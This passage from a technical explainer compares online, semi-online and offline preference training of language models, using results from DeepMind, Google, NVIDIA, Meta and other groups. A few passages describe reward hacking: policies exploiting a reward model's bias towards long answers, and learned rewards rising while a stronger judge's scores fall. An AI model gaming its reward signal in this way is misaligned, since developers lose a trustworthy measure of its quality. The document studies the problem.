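Tang and colleagues also varied the amount of shuffling. The win rate at a given KL divergence dropped only once the shuffling became substantial. A response therefore doesn't have to come from exactly the current policy.

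### Quality, judgment, loss and size

Training on the fixed datasets might also have worked less well because their responses were poor. Tang and colleagues tested this by generating both responses in every pair with the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, and labelling the pairs with the golden model. A policy trained offline on these pairs improved only slightly on the starting model and stayed far below the policy that generated them. IPO's theory predicts a better outcome, but it assumes that the data include every possible response, and the final policy generated only a narrow range of them.

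Offline training benefited more from responses close to the starting model's than from higher-quality ones. It did better on pairs that matched a response from the starting model with one from the online policy after 800 updates than on pairs that matched responses from the online policy after 800 and 4,000 updates. Both kinds of pair set a weaker policy against a stronger one. The original pairs were a strong baseline. The starting model had been through supervised fine-tuning on both responses in every pair, so it already wrote text much like the dataset's. A developer who downloads pairs written by unrelated models lacks this advantage and might see a larger gap between offline and online training.

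Another possible explanation is that the separate preference model judges responses better than the policy does. The preference model was 70% to 90% accurate on its training pairs, while the offline policies peaked at about 70% when Tang and colleagues used their log-ratios to pick the better response. But offline policies that judged better didn't write better, and the online policies wrote the best responses despite being no better than chance at judging the fixed pairs. This complicates the account in which online training works better because judging is easier than writing, though an accurate preference model may well help online training.

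The probabilities of the responses suggest why. In every run, the policy became less likely to write the chosen responses in the fixed dataset, and their probability fell most steeply in the offline runs. This fits the weakness described earlier, in which the loss stays low while probability moves to responses outside the data. In an online run, the policy soon samples such responses, and the preference model judges them.

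If pushing responses down causes the trouble, a loss that only imitates the chosen response should avoid it. Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with such a loss on three datasets. Online training still did better on two of them, but this time training on the shuffled data matched the online run. This is probably because imitation pulls the policy towards much the same mixture of good responses whatever their order, while the effect of pushing a response down depends on how likely it was at that point in training. Order therefore seems to matter more for contrastive losses such as IPO and DPO than for imitation.

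Larger policies narrowed the gap but did not close it. The team trained policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters with the same small preference model. On two of three tasks, the best results from shuffled data moved closer to the best online results as the policy grew. The gap narrowed more slowly for training on the original pairs. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the larger models trained for fewer steps and with smaller batches.

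### Labels from a stronger model

In the DeepMind comparison, both arms start from the same preference information. A developer who has a stronger model can instead use it to judge the new responses, which adds information that the fixed pairs lack. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) did this with Google's PaLM 2 models. The smallest, PaLM 2-XS, was the policy. At each update it generated two responses to every prompt, and the large version, PaLM 2-L, chose between them. PaLM 2-L scored each pair in both orders, and the team averaged the scores to cancel any preference for the response shown first. The offline arm trained on existing pairs labelled by humans.

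Human raters then compared the best online policy with the best offline one. The table includes SLiC, a loss that stops pushing the two log-ratios apart once the gap between them is large enough.

| Task | Loss | Online better | Tie | Offline better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| Helpfulness | DPO | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmlessness | DPO | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |
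| Summaries | IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% |
| Summaries | SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% |

These percentages suggest small samples, since they fit totals of between 54 and 99 comparisons per row, but chance can't plausibly explain margins this wide. The online policy wrote longer summaries, but length doesn't fully explain the margins either, because raters also scored it higher than the other policies when they compared summaries of similar length.

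Online DPO was more stable than offline DPO during training. With Google's Gemini Pro as the judge, offline DPO's win rate against the starting model dropped sharply after about 3,500 updates, while online DPO kept improving and overtook it after about 4,000. The team used the best checkpoint from each method for the human comparison, so offline DPO's late drop doesn't explain the results in the table.

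The labeller may account for much of it. Changing from offline to online also meant changing from human verdicts to those of PaLM 2-L, and the gain depended heavily on that model. When Guo and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with smaller labellers, Gemini Pro preferred the online policy to the offline one on these shares of prompts:

| Labeller for the online arm | Online policy's win rate against offline DPO |
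|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS, the same size as the policy | 35.8% |
| PaLM 2-S | 46.7% |
| PaLM 2-L | 82.1% |

Fresh responses judged by a weak labeller therefore did worse than old responses judged by humans. Human raters saw a much smaller difference for the weakest labeller, giving the online policy 3.41 out of 5 and the offline one 3.46. A weak labeller isn't always a handicap. On the helpfulness task, with PaLM 2-S as the policy and the smaller PaLM 2-XS as the labeller, the online policy still won 59.4% of comparisons with offline DPO.

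How the stronger model's preferences reach the policy also matters. Guo and colleagues ran online DPO with a fixed reward model in place of direct verdicts from PaLM 2-L. The resulting policy won less than 30% of comparisons with the one that PaLM 2-L had supervised directly. They suggest that the reward model may become less accurate as the policy's text changes. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked the AI annotator for a numerical reward, where Guo and colleagues had asked for a choice. The rewards agreed with human judgments more often than the choices did, and the resulting policies beat those trained with Guo's method and with online RLHF. Their method also replaces the DPO loss with weighted imitation, so the better feedback may not fully explain the improvement.

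### When the online arm has only the old pairs

An experiment at NVIDIA shows how much the result can change when only the labeller is different. In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treated the reward model Nemotron-4-340B-RM as the true judge. They fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 100,000 responses. These models then answered 120,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, and the judge scored the answers to make the offline data.

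Two online arms used the same loss as the offline one. This loss resembles DPO, but fits the policy's log-ratios to the size of the reward differences as well as their direction. In one online arm, the judge scored the new responses. In the other, the team scored them with a reward model trained on the offline pairs, as a developer with only human-labelled data would have to do. The table gives win rates against the fine-tuned starting model, according to the judge, with four responses per prompt in every arm.

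| Model and test prompts | Offline, judge's scores | Online, judge's scores | Online, learned reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, chatbot prompts | 70.2% | 78.6% | 57.3% |
| 8B, AlpacaEval | 72.3% | 77.9% | 58.5% |
| 70B, chatbot prompts | 77.1% | 85.7% | 52.9% |
| 70B, AlpacaEval | 81.0% | 85.5% | 52.2% |

When the judge was available, fresh responses added 4 to 9 points. With a learned reward model, online training did much worse than offline training and, at 70 billion parameters, barely improved on the starting model. During those runs, the learned reward kept rising after the judge's score began to fall. The team chose every checkpoint by the judge's score on separate prompts, so stopping too late can't explain the poor results.

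This conflicts with the DeepMind finding, where the online arm also had only a learned imitation of the judge but still won. Swamy and colleagues also found a gain from an online round with a reward model trained only on the original comparisons. Several differences could be responsible. The DeepMind team measured win rates on prompts from the training set, where the learned preference model had already been trained on verdicts, while the NVIDIA team used new prompts. DeepMind's judge was an 11-billion-parameter model trained on the same prompts and responses, which may have made it easier to imitate than a general-purpose judge of 340 billion parameters. Neither paper tests these possibilities. Sun and colleagues suspect that their reward-model training, which they describe as naive, was responsible, and conclude that offline methods can compete when a developer has only a set of labelled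 pairs.

Before committing to online training, a developer can check whether the reward model reliably ranks new responses from the current policy as human raters do. If it doesn't, generating more responses will mostly give the policy more errors to learn from.

### Several rounds of offline training

With the judge available, the NVIDIA team also compared the two approaches over three rounds at 70 billion parameters. The offline version generated a new dataset from the latest policy at the start of each round, while the online version generated data throughout. Both replaced the reference model with the latest policy after each round.

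| Round | Offline, chatbot prompts | Online, chatbot prompts | Offline, AlpacaEval | Online, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9% | 85.7% | 79.3% | 85.5% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 88.3% | 88.1% | 88.0% |
| 3 | 90.3% | 90.1% | 92.2% | 93.8% |

The online approach's lead of almost 10 points on the chatbot prompts vanished by the third round. This is partly a ceiling effect, since neither approach can gain much once it wins nine comparisons in ten. The judge's average score has no such ceiling, and the online lead on it still shrank from 0.16 to 0.08. For comparison, the first offline round raised that score by 0.28.

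Each round also brought new prompts and a new reference model, so fresh responses are only one source of the improvement. The online arm required more computation, so the team stopped it after at most 250 updates, or about 16,000 prompts per round, while the offline arm used 100,000 or more. In this comparison, a second round of offline training on the policy's own responses gained about as much as switching to online training in the first round, which makes it an option for developers who can't generate text during training.

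### Models that learn more from other models' answers

The comparisons so far mostly involve a policy that can already write decent answers. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025), presented at ICLR 2026, includes models that can't. The researchers labelled both the fixed pairs and the new ones with PairRM, a small preference model, which avoided the change of labeller that complicates Guo's result. The fixed responses came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers from many models, some much stronger than those being trained. The model being trained wrote the new responses.

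Each model went through two rounds of DPO, and each round used either UltraFeedback's responses ("fixed") or the model's own ("own"). The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percent, for every combination.

| Training | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Fixed | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
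| Own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Fixed, then fixed | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Fixed, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 2.0 |
| Own, then fixed | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 2.2 |

Llama 3 Instruct, which Meta had already trained on preferences, gained more from its own responses than from fixed pairs in every round. Phi-2 and Qwen got worse when their first round used their own responses. The supervised fine-tuned version of Zephyr gained more from fixed pairs at first, but after one round on them, it gained 12.5 points from its own responses and only 3.0 from more fixed pairs. Using its own responses first and fixed pairs second left it 11 points lower than the opposite order.

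Sun, Li and colleagues explain this with their "alignment stage assumption". In an early "preference injection" stage, a model knows too little about human preferences to produce good examples, and it benefits from diverse responses. In a later "preference fine-tuning" stage, it can find good responses itself, and their quality matters more.

To test diversity and quality separately from which model wrote the responses, the researchers trained Zephyr on pairs from Llama 3 Instruct. These responses were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied, and they were off-policy for Zephyr. In the first round, the Llama pairs added 5.4 points, about the same as Zephyr's own responses and less than half as much as the fixed pairs. They added 8.6 points when used after a round on fixed pairs. Higher quality could therefore explain much of the gain in the second round, although Zephyr's own responses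 added 4 points more. Without the correction for length, the two sources tied at about 37%.

The first-round result resembles one from DeepMind, where training on pairs written entirely by one strong policy improved a starting model only a little. UltraFeedback's pairs contain answers from models of very different ability, which may be why they improved Zephyr more.

### A test before training

The stage assumption would be of little use if a developer could identify the stage only after training. Sun, Li and colleagues propose a test that needs only responses and a preference model:

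1. Take two responses from the current policy and two from the fixed dataset for each prompt.
2. Let the preference model compare each of the policy's responses with each of the dataset's.
3. If the policy's responses win more than half of the comparisons, train on them. Otherwise use the fixed pairs.

The policy's share of wins was 62% for Llama 3 at the start, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2. After a round on fixed pairs, Zephyr's share rose to 66%, and its own responses became the better choice. (The paper's formula for the score has the two counts the wrong way round, but its algorithm and results agree with the version here.)

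Across five models with three starting points each, the test identified the better source in 14 of 15 cases. The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses. This count overstates the test's accuracy, because several of the differences between the two sources are too small to trust. For Pythia, all three were below 0.6 points on a benchmark of 805 prompts. The test also failed badly in one run with SLiC. Llama 3 scored 66% after a round on fixed pairs, but training on its own responses then cut its win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%.

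The test effectively measures which source the preference model rates higher, so the "stage" depends partly on the dataset. The same policy could pass against a weak dataset and fail against a strong one. The test is still worth running before a developer builds an online loop, because it takes only a few thousand short generations.

### Where the best responses lie

Whether fresh responses help also depends on how likely the starting model already is to write good ones. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, using three tasks with exactly defined rewards. The first rewarded shorter responses, so the best ones were far from what the reference model usually wrote. In the second, the reward peaked at 203 tokens, the average length in the dataset, so the reference model already wrote good responses often.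 The third also rewarded shorter responses, but the team truncated most of the responses in the preference data, making them unlike the reference model's output.

The experiment varied how fresh the responses were by changing how many the policy generated at a time. Each update used 64 responses. When the policy generated 64 at once, every update used responses from the current policy. When it generated 256, the last of the four updates used responses that were three updates old.

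With PPO and a learned reward model, training on fresher responses moved the model towards short answers faster, and the difference was greater when the preference data were skewed. When the reward peaked at the average length, freshness made almost no difference, and with other algorithms the freshest runs were sometimes unstable. Tajwar and colleagues then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark with simulated human preferences, and two on-policy methods again did better with fresher responses.

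They also compared DPO on fixed pairs with an on-policy version, which used new pairs ranked by a reward model. On both tasks that rewarded short responses, the on-policy version learned faster and reached a better result, and it also beat on-policy reinforcement learning. When responses of the best length were already common, all the methods performed about equally well. In the toy case from the previous section, this would be like starting with a policy that already writes C most of the time. Fixed samples would then include plenty of C, so fresh ones would add little.

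Tajwar's account can be reconciled with the results for weak models, though it seems to imply that fresh samples should help Phi-2 most, since good responses are surely rare for it. The rewards for length let a policy improve in small steps, because almost any batch includes some responses that are shorter than others. Phi-2, however, would have to produce answers that PairRM rates well, and two rounds of sampling may contain almost none. Fresh responses are most useful when better answers are rare in the fixed data but the policy still writes them now and then. If it almost never does, a stronger model has to supply them.

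### Evidence from late 2025 and 2026

More recent studies have found similar results and increasingly combine the two sources. Lanchantin and colleagues found a large advantage for fresh responses. *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) reports that online and hybrid methods clearly beat purely offline ones on three chat benchmarks (AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench), and that its own method, MetaAPO, did better than all of them. MetaAPO estimates how much new responses to each prompt would help, generates them only where it expects a gain, and keeps using the varied offline pairs. It therefore chooses between sources for each prompt, while the test from Sun, Li and colleagues makes that choice for a whole round.

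Online preference training still can't by itself find good behaviour that the model rarely shows, according to the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026).

The controlled experiments also lag behind current models. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (September 2026) compares iterative and offline training on Pythia-2.8B, from a model family released in 2023. The largest policy in any of the comparisons above has 70 billion parameters. It gained 8.6 points from online training with a reliable judge and lost 24 points with a learned one.

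## How often to generate new responses

Semi-online training generates new responses at intervals, less often than at every update but without keeping the dataset fixed. The shuffling test by Tang and colleagues suggested that slightly stale responses do no harm. Longer intervals make training more efficient, mainly because the processors spend less time waiting for each other, so it helps to know how long the interval can be before the win rate drops.

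### One loop, several intervals

Lanchantin and colleagues varied the interval $s$ in the training loop described earlier. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for up to 1,500 updates on the 1,000 WildChat prompts, using the Athene reward model's scores to form the pairs. The DPO runs differed only in $s$. A GRPO run with $s = 1$ allows a comparison between DPO and another loss on equally fresh responses.

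From each run, the team kept the checkpoint with the highest length-adjusted reward on about 470 other prompts. Two versions of GPT-4 then judged its responses on AlpacaEval 2.0, with the correction for length, and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena. The scores are percentages.

| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
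|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, $s = 10$ | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, $s = 5$ | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| DPO, $s = 1$ | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, $s = 1$ | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

In the first column, online DPO scores 29.9 points more than offline DPO, and refreshing every ten updates gains 28.4 of those points. The remaining difference is small enough to be chance. The exception is Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge, where $s = 10$ scores 7.4 points less than $s = 1$, well outside the margins of error of about two points. An interval of five shows no such loss, but it scores slightly less than ten with the older judge, so the scores don't decline steadily as the interval grows. The margins also leave out variation between training runs, which makes it hard to rank the three intervals.

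The gap between offline and online is much larger here than the 4 to 9 points in NVIDIA's comparison with a reliable judge. Some of it may come from repetition. At 32 prompts per update, 1,500 updates go through the 1,000 prompts 48 times. An online run generates new responses on every pass, whereas an offline run that stored its responses at the start would train on the same 1,000 pairs each time.

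### Why an interval of 100 failed on chat

Lanchantin and colleagues found $s = 100$ too unstable on the chat prompts to include in the comparison. On mathematics, where a program checked the answers, the same interval worked well. These are the percentages of problems solved, averaged over 50 attempts at each problem:

| Training | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
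| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| DPO, $s = 1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO, $s = 1$ | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

The runs with refreshed responses all solved about the same number of problems and did better than offline DPO. AMC23 is a small set of competition problems, and its scores have a standard error of about five points, which is too large to distinguish between the refresh intervals.

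It is tempting to conclude that checked answers make old responses safe and learned rewards make them dangerous. But the two sets of runs also differed in other ways that affect stability:

- *Prompts.* An interval of 100 updates covers the 1,000 chat prompts three times before the generator receives new weights. The mathematics runs drew on more than 250,000 problems, so 100 updates used about 6,400 of them without repeating any.
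- *Penalty.* The coefficient $\beta$ was 0.1 for mathematics and 0.01 for chat.
- *Reference model.* On mathematics, the semi-online and online DPO runs updated it together with the generator. On chat it stayed frozen.
- *Optimizer.* Adam, the standard optimizer, divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients plus a small constant. The constant was 10,000 times larger for mathematics, which prevents large steps when the gradients are tiny.

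The team often saw DPO runs diverge suddenly, and found that raising the Adam constant made this less common. The failure at $s = 100$ may be due more to this constant and the number of prompts than to the age of the responses, so a developer who needs a long interval on chat could start by changing the constant and collecting more prompts.

### Longer answers and weaker mathematics

Even in the stable chat runs, online and semi-online training made responses longer because the Athene reward model tends to score longer responses higher. Refreshing can compound this bias, since each new batch contains longer responses to choose from. Choosing checkpoints by length-adjusted reward reduced the problem, and AlpacaEval corrects for length, so longer answers can't easily explain the gains there. Lanchantin and colleagues still think the policy may have exploited the reward model to some extent.

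Online DPO on the chat prompts alone also lowered the model's mathematics scores, from 47.4% to 35.0% on MATH500 and from 23.7% to 15.0% on AMC23. Adding mathematics problems to the same run, with the checker as their reward, prevented this decline. The resulting model scored 57.3% on MATH500, and its AlpacaEval win rate with GPT-4o as judge was 65.6%, compared with 62.8% for chat-only training in the same set of evaluations.

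Training on the two kinds of prompt one after the other was less reliable. Training on mathematics and then chat left the MATH500 score at 33.3%, while training on chat and then mathematics brought it to 54.7%. The chat win rate improved in both cases, so measuring only that would not have revealed the loss in mathematics.

### A few large rounds

Iterative DPO sits near the offline end of the range. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, published a complete open recipe for it, starting from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters that they had fine-tuned themselves. Each of three rounds had the same steps:

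1. Take 20,000 new prompts.
2. Let the latest policy write several responses to each (the paper gives both 8 and 16), half of them at a higher sampling temperature for variety.
3. Rank the responses with a reward model trained on public preference data, and pair the best with the worst.
4. Train with DPO for two passes, keeping the original fine-tuned model as the reference.

With 128 pairs per update, two passes over one round's pairs took about 310 updates. The original model generated the first round's responses, so the generator's weights were updated only twice during the run. Each round continued training from the previous round's policy. Earlier projects had instead restarted from the fine-tuned model and trained on all the accumulated pairs. Dong and colleagues found that continuing halved the training time with no loss of performance.

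The final model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 31.3%, compared with 22.5% for offline DPO and 10.2% before preference training. On Arena-Hard the figures were 29.1%, 22.4% and 5.6%. The gains over offline DPO don't isolate the effect of generating new responses, because the offline run used a different public dataset, Nectar, and passed through it only once.

The choice of reward model had a similarly large effect. When Dong and colleagues ran the same recipe with another open reward model, UltraRM-13B, the AlpacaEval score was 20.7%, lower than for offline DPO. Subtracting a length penalty from their own reward model's scores raised the AlpacaEval score to 38.1% but reduced the Arena-Hard score to 22.1%.

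Their model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rose from 74.2% to 80.7%. The training prompts included mathematics and code, and the reward model had learned from comparisons of answers to such problems. Refreshing the responses therefore does not inevitably cause a fall like the one in MATH500 scores after training on WildChat.

Dong and colleagues show progress between rounds only as a graph. In Kim and colleagues' on-policy DPO training and NVIDIA's offline training, each round gained less than the one before. Later rounds still cost as much as early ones, and *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* identifies repeated generation and annotation as the main expense of iterative DPO.

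Large rounds make most sense when labels arrive slowly. Anthropic and Meta collected new human comparisons of responses from updated models when training early versions of Claude and Llama 2. People can't judge a new batch every minute, so the speed of labelling limits how often it is useful to generate responses. A reward model removes this limit, and generation speed becomes the main concern.

### Generating and training at the same time

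In a simple online loop, generation and training alternate, so the processors for each sit idle while the other runs. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) runs both at once. While the policy trains on one batch, the generator generates the next with the weights it already has, so the responses are one update old when the policy trains on them.

Before building this system, they measured how much staleness training can tolerate. They trained Pythia models to summarise forum posts, using a design like that of Tang and colleagues. A "gold" reward model with 6.7 billion parameters replaced human raters, and a smaller reward model guided the policy. The generator wrote $N$ batches at a time and received new weights after the policy had made one update on each batch, so $N$ corresponds to $s$. Every run had 256 updates, so at $N = 64$, the largest value, the generator received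 new weights only three times after the start.

With PPO and a policy of 410 million parameters, $N = 1$ and $N = 2$ gave similar results. As $N$ grew further, the policy's win rate against human-written summaries, as judged by the gold model, fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of $N$. The policy also drifted less from its starting point. When Noukhovitch and colleagues plotted win rate against drift, the points for every $N$ fell on the same curve, so old responses slowed PPO down but did not increase the drift needed to reach a given win rate. The offline policies that Tang and colleagues trained did worse even at equal KL, so a moderately stale run may have a better chance than an offline one of catching up with more updates.

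The effect of using older responses depended heavily on the loss. PPO did best with fresh responses but lost much of its advantage as they aged. RLOO, a simpler method that compares each response's reward with that of another response to the same prompt, also lost much of its advantage. Online DPO kept far more of its performance and was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount at $N = 64$.

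DPO's tolerance of old responses might come from training on two responses to each prompt. To test this, the team sampled two responses and trained the policy to imitate the better one. This method performed poorly with old responses, so DPO's tolerance probably comes from contrasting a good response with a bad one.

Staleness hurt larger policies less. At 410 million parameters, online DPO with $N = 16$ and $N = 32$ fell well short of the best combination of win rate and drift, but at 2.8 billion even $N = 64$ came close. A larger reward model reduced drift at a given win rate but didn't make old responses less harmful.

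In the real asynchronous runs, online DPO trained on responses from a policy one update old and matched the synchronous version's win rate and drift at all three policy sizes. The largest run finished 25% faster, but this overstates the benefit of asynchrony because the synchronous version generated text with the training software, while the asynchronous one used vLLM, a library built for fast generation.

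A larger test on a chatbot was a fairer comparison because both versions trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on eight processors, reserving one for generation with vLLM. After training, GPT-4o preferred each version's answers to human-written ones on 57.2% of prompts, up from 31.8% before.

The paper gives two sets of times for these runs. In the main results, the time falls from 230 to 142 minutes (38%), but in the appendix it falls from 213 to 154 minutes (28%). The measured time per update also fell by 28%, from 54 to 39 seconds, which supports the smaller figure. Asynchronous PPO scored 52.6% and synchronous PPO 53.0%, so training on responses that are one update old seems harmless for PPO too.

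Noukhovitch and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, checking answers instead of using a reward model. Asynchronous training cut the time from 218 to 129 minutes and reached 52.6% accuracy, compared with 52.2% for the synchronous run.

Open recipes have since adopted one-step asynchrony. The Allen Institute for AI used it for Tülu 3, whose online stage relied on verifiable rewards. Lambert still describes scoring the responses before the next update as the default for policy-gradient methods such as PPO, but adds that open tools commonly run training and generation as separate processes that exchange text and weights. Copying the weights less often would also make it easier to spread a run over several data centres.

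Work on reasoning models has tried both eliminating staleness and allowing much more of it. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) overlaps generation and training without staleness by keeping the generating policy fixed while a pipeline passes its responses to the trainer. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, use much older responses and correct for their staleness, which keeps training stable at a staleness of 128 updates. They tested this on mathematics and general reasoning, so it doesn't establish a safe limit for preference training.

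### When to move the reference model

A developer can update the generator while keeping the reference model frozen, as Dong and colleagues did, or update both together, as Lanchantin and colleagues did on mathematics.

If the reference moves with the generator at $s = 1$, the policy and the reference are identical at the start of every update, so both log-ratios are zero and the gradient weight is $\sigma(0) = 0.5$ for every pair. Even the well-learned pair in the wine-stain example, whose weight had fallen to 0.12, would return to 0.5 each time. The coefficient $\beta$ then only scales the gradient, and the learning rate and the length of the run determine how far the policy can drift. At $s = 10$, the reference restrains the policy within each interval of ten updates, but not over the whole run.

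This looser arrangement was more stable on mathematics. With a frozen reference, response length tended to collapse in online DPO runs, and the reward on held-out problems fell with it. Short responses were more often correct early in training, and in the collapsed runs the policy shortened its responses too much. Lanchantin and colleagues suspect that the collapse happens because the lengths form two clusters, one very short and one very long. This doesn't explain why a moving reference prevents it.

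For learned rewards, the evidence on resetting the reference is mixed. Each reset gives the policy more freedom to exploit errors in the reward model, as the toy case showed, and Kim and colleagues got slightly better results when they limited the accumulated drift. The strong chat results at $s = 10$ and $s = 1$ also came from a frozen reference. However, NVIDIA's policies kept improving over three rounds with a new reference each time, although their reward came from the same model that judged them. Lanchantin and colleagues also cite an experiment by Xu and colleagues on tasks without checkable answers, in which semi-online DPO could beat on-policy DPO when the reference was updated more often.

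A frozen reference is the safer default when a learned reward model scores the responses. If progress stalls, the developer can try replacing the reference once per round while still measuring the KL divergence from the original model. If the run uses a replay buffer, the developer must recompute the reference log-probabilities of stored responses after each replacement.

### A worked schedule

The chatbot timings from Noukhovitch and colleagues make it possible to estimate the cost of different intervals. Generating a batch took 21 seconds on one processor, and training on it took 33 seconds on the other seven. Suppose a run has 1,000 updates, and the generator starts writing the batches for an interval as soon as it receives new weights. The policy can begin training when the first batch is ready. Generation is faster than training, so the remaining batches are always ready in time, and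 the training processors wait only once per interval. An interval of $s$ updates takes $21 + 33s$ seconds, or on average

$$33 + \frac{21}{s} \text{ seconds per update.}$$

The last row of the table is the one-step asynchronous schedule, in which the generator always works one batch ahead.

| Schedule | Copies of the weights | Time spent waiting for responses | Total time | Staleness, in updates |
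|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s = 1$ | 1,000 | 5.8 hours | 15.0 hours | 0 |
| $s = 10$ | 100 | 35 minutes | 9.8 hours | 0 to 9, average 4.5 |
| $s = 100$ | 10 | 3.5 minutes | 9.2 hours | 0 to 99, average 49.5 |
| One step behind | 1,000 | 21 seconds | 9.2 hours | 1 |

Every schedule generates the same 1,000 batches, which takes the generator 5.8 hours, so a longer interval saves only waiting time. Increasing $s$ from 1 to 10 saves more than five hours. Increasing it to 100 saves another half hour but makes the responses eleven times as old on average. The one-step schedule is in theory as fast as $s = 100$ with hardly any staleness, but running both processes at once and copying the weights slowed each update to 39 seconds, which would bring the one-step total to 10.8 hours. The longer intervals would also lose some time to running both processes at once, but less to copying.

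If responses were long enough that a batch took 60 seconds to generate, an update would take 93 seconds at $s = 1$, 63 at $s = 10$ and 60 at $s = 100$. Beyond ten updates, the developer would gain far more by adding processors for generation than by lengthening the interval. Lambert also notes that a single response can take much longer than the others in its batch. At $s = 1$ the whole run waits for it, while at $s = 10$ the generator can usually continue with the next batch.

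These estimates assume that every schedule can use the same learning rate, which may not be true. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied the schedule and the learning rate on Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, using checked answers. The highest stable learning rate fell roughly in proportion to $1/s$. By that rule, a run already near its limit at $s = 10$ would need a learning rate ten times lower at $s = 100$, and the extra updates would take far longer than the half hour saved.

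Lowering the learning rate too little only delayed the collapse. Among the runs that collapsed, halving the rate roughly doubled the number of updates beforehand, so a short trial can look stable at a setting that fails later. The experiments didn't include DPO or a learned reward, and DPO may allow a higher limit because it tolerates old responses better. A developer who lengthens the interval should still retest the learning rate over the full length of the planned run.

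## Forming preference pairs and mixing in older data

After the reward model scores a batch of responses, the developer decides which ones to pair. This choice determines which differences between responses the policy learns from.

### Eight answers to one question

Suppose the generator adds four answers to the original four for the question about red wine on a cotton shirt. The numbers are again invented. The "true" score is what a perfect predictor of human preference would give.

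| Response | Tokens | Reward-model score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| E: long and well formatted, with one confident mistake | 340 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| A: clear steps in the right order | 120 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| B: correct but padded | 210 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| F: correct but terse | 130 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| G: leaves out a step | 100 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| C: a single vague sentence | 15 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| D: recommends a hot iron | 90 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
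| H: drifts into unrelated text | 60 | −3.6 | −3.2 |

The mean score is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1.8. Common pairing rules give these results:

| Rule | Chosen | Rejected | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | E | H | 6.0 |
| Best against a random other | E | Any of the other seven | 0.3 to 6.0 |
| Best against the response nearest to one standard deviation below the mean | E | D | 3.0 |
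| Two random responses | The higher-scoring one | The lower-scoring one | 0 to 6.0, average 2.1 |
| Two random responses, minimum gap 1.2 | The higher-scoring one | The lower-scoring one | 1.3 to 6.0 |

A is the best answer, but every rule that picks the highest-scoring answer chooses E, which the reward model overrates by 1.3. Of the 28 possible pairs, the reward model ranks three wrongly, placing E above A, B and F, and it ties B with F. Requiring a score gap of at least 1.2 removes the three errors and the tie, leaving 16 pairs. It also removes some correct comparisons, such as A against B, which would teach the policy not to pad its answers. Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one gets the order right, but still trains the policy to favour E.

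Choosing the highest-scoring response tends to select one that the reward model overrates. Suppose that true scores have a standard deviation of 1 and that the reward model adds independent errors with the same standard deviation. The highest of eight scores is then on average 2.0 above the mean, but that response's true score is only 1.0 above it. With 200 candidates, the figures are 3.9 and 1.9. Generating more candidates still yields better responses, but half of the apparent improvement is error. Real reward models can do worse because their errors are not independent. For example, if a model scores long answers too highly, generating more candidates produces more long answers that it may overrate.

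### Ties and length

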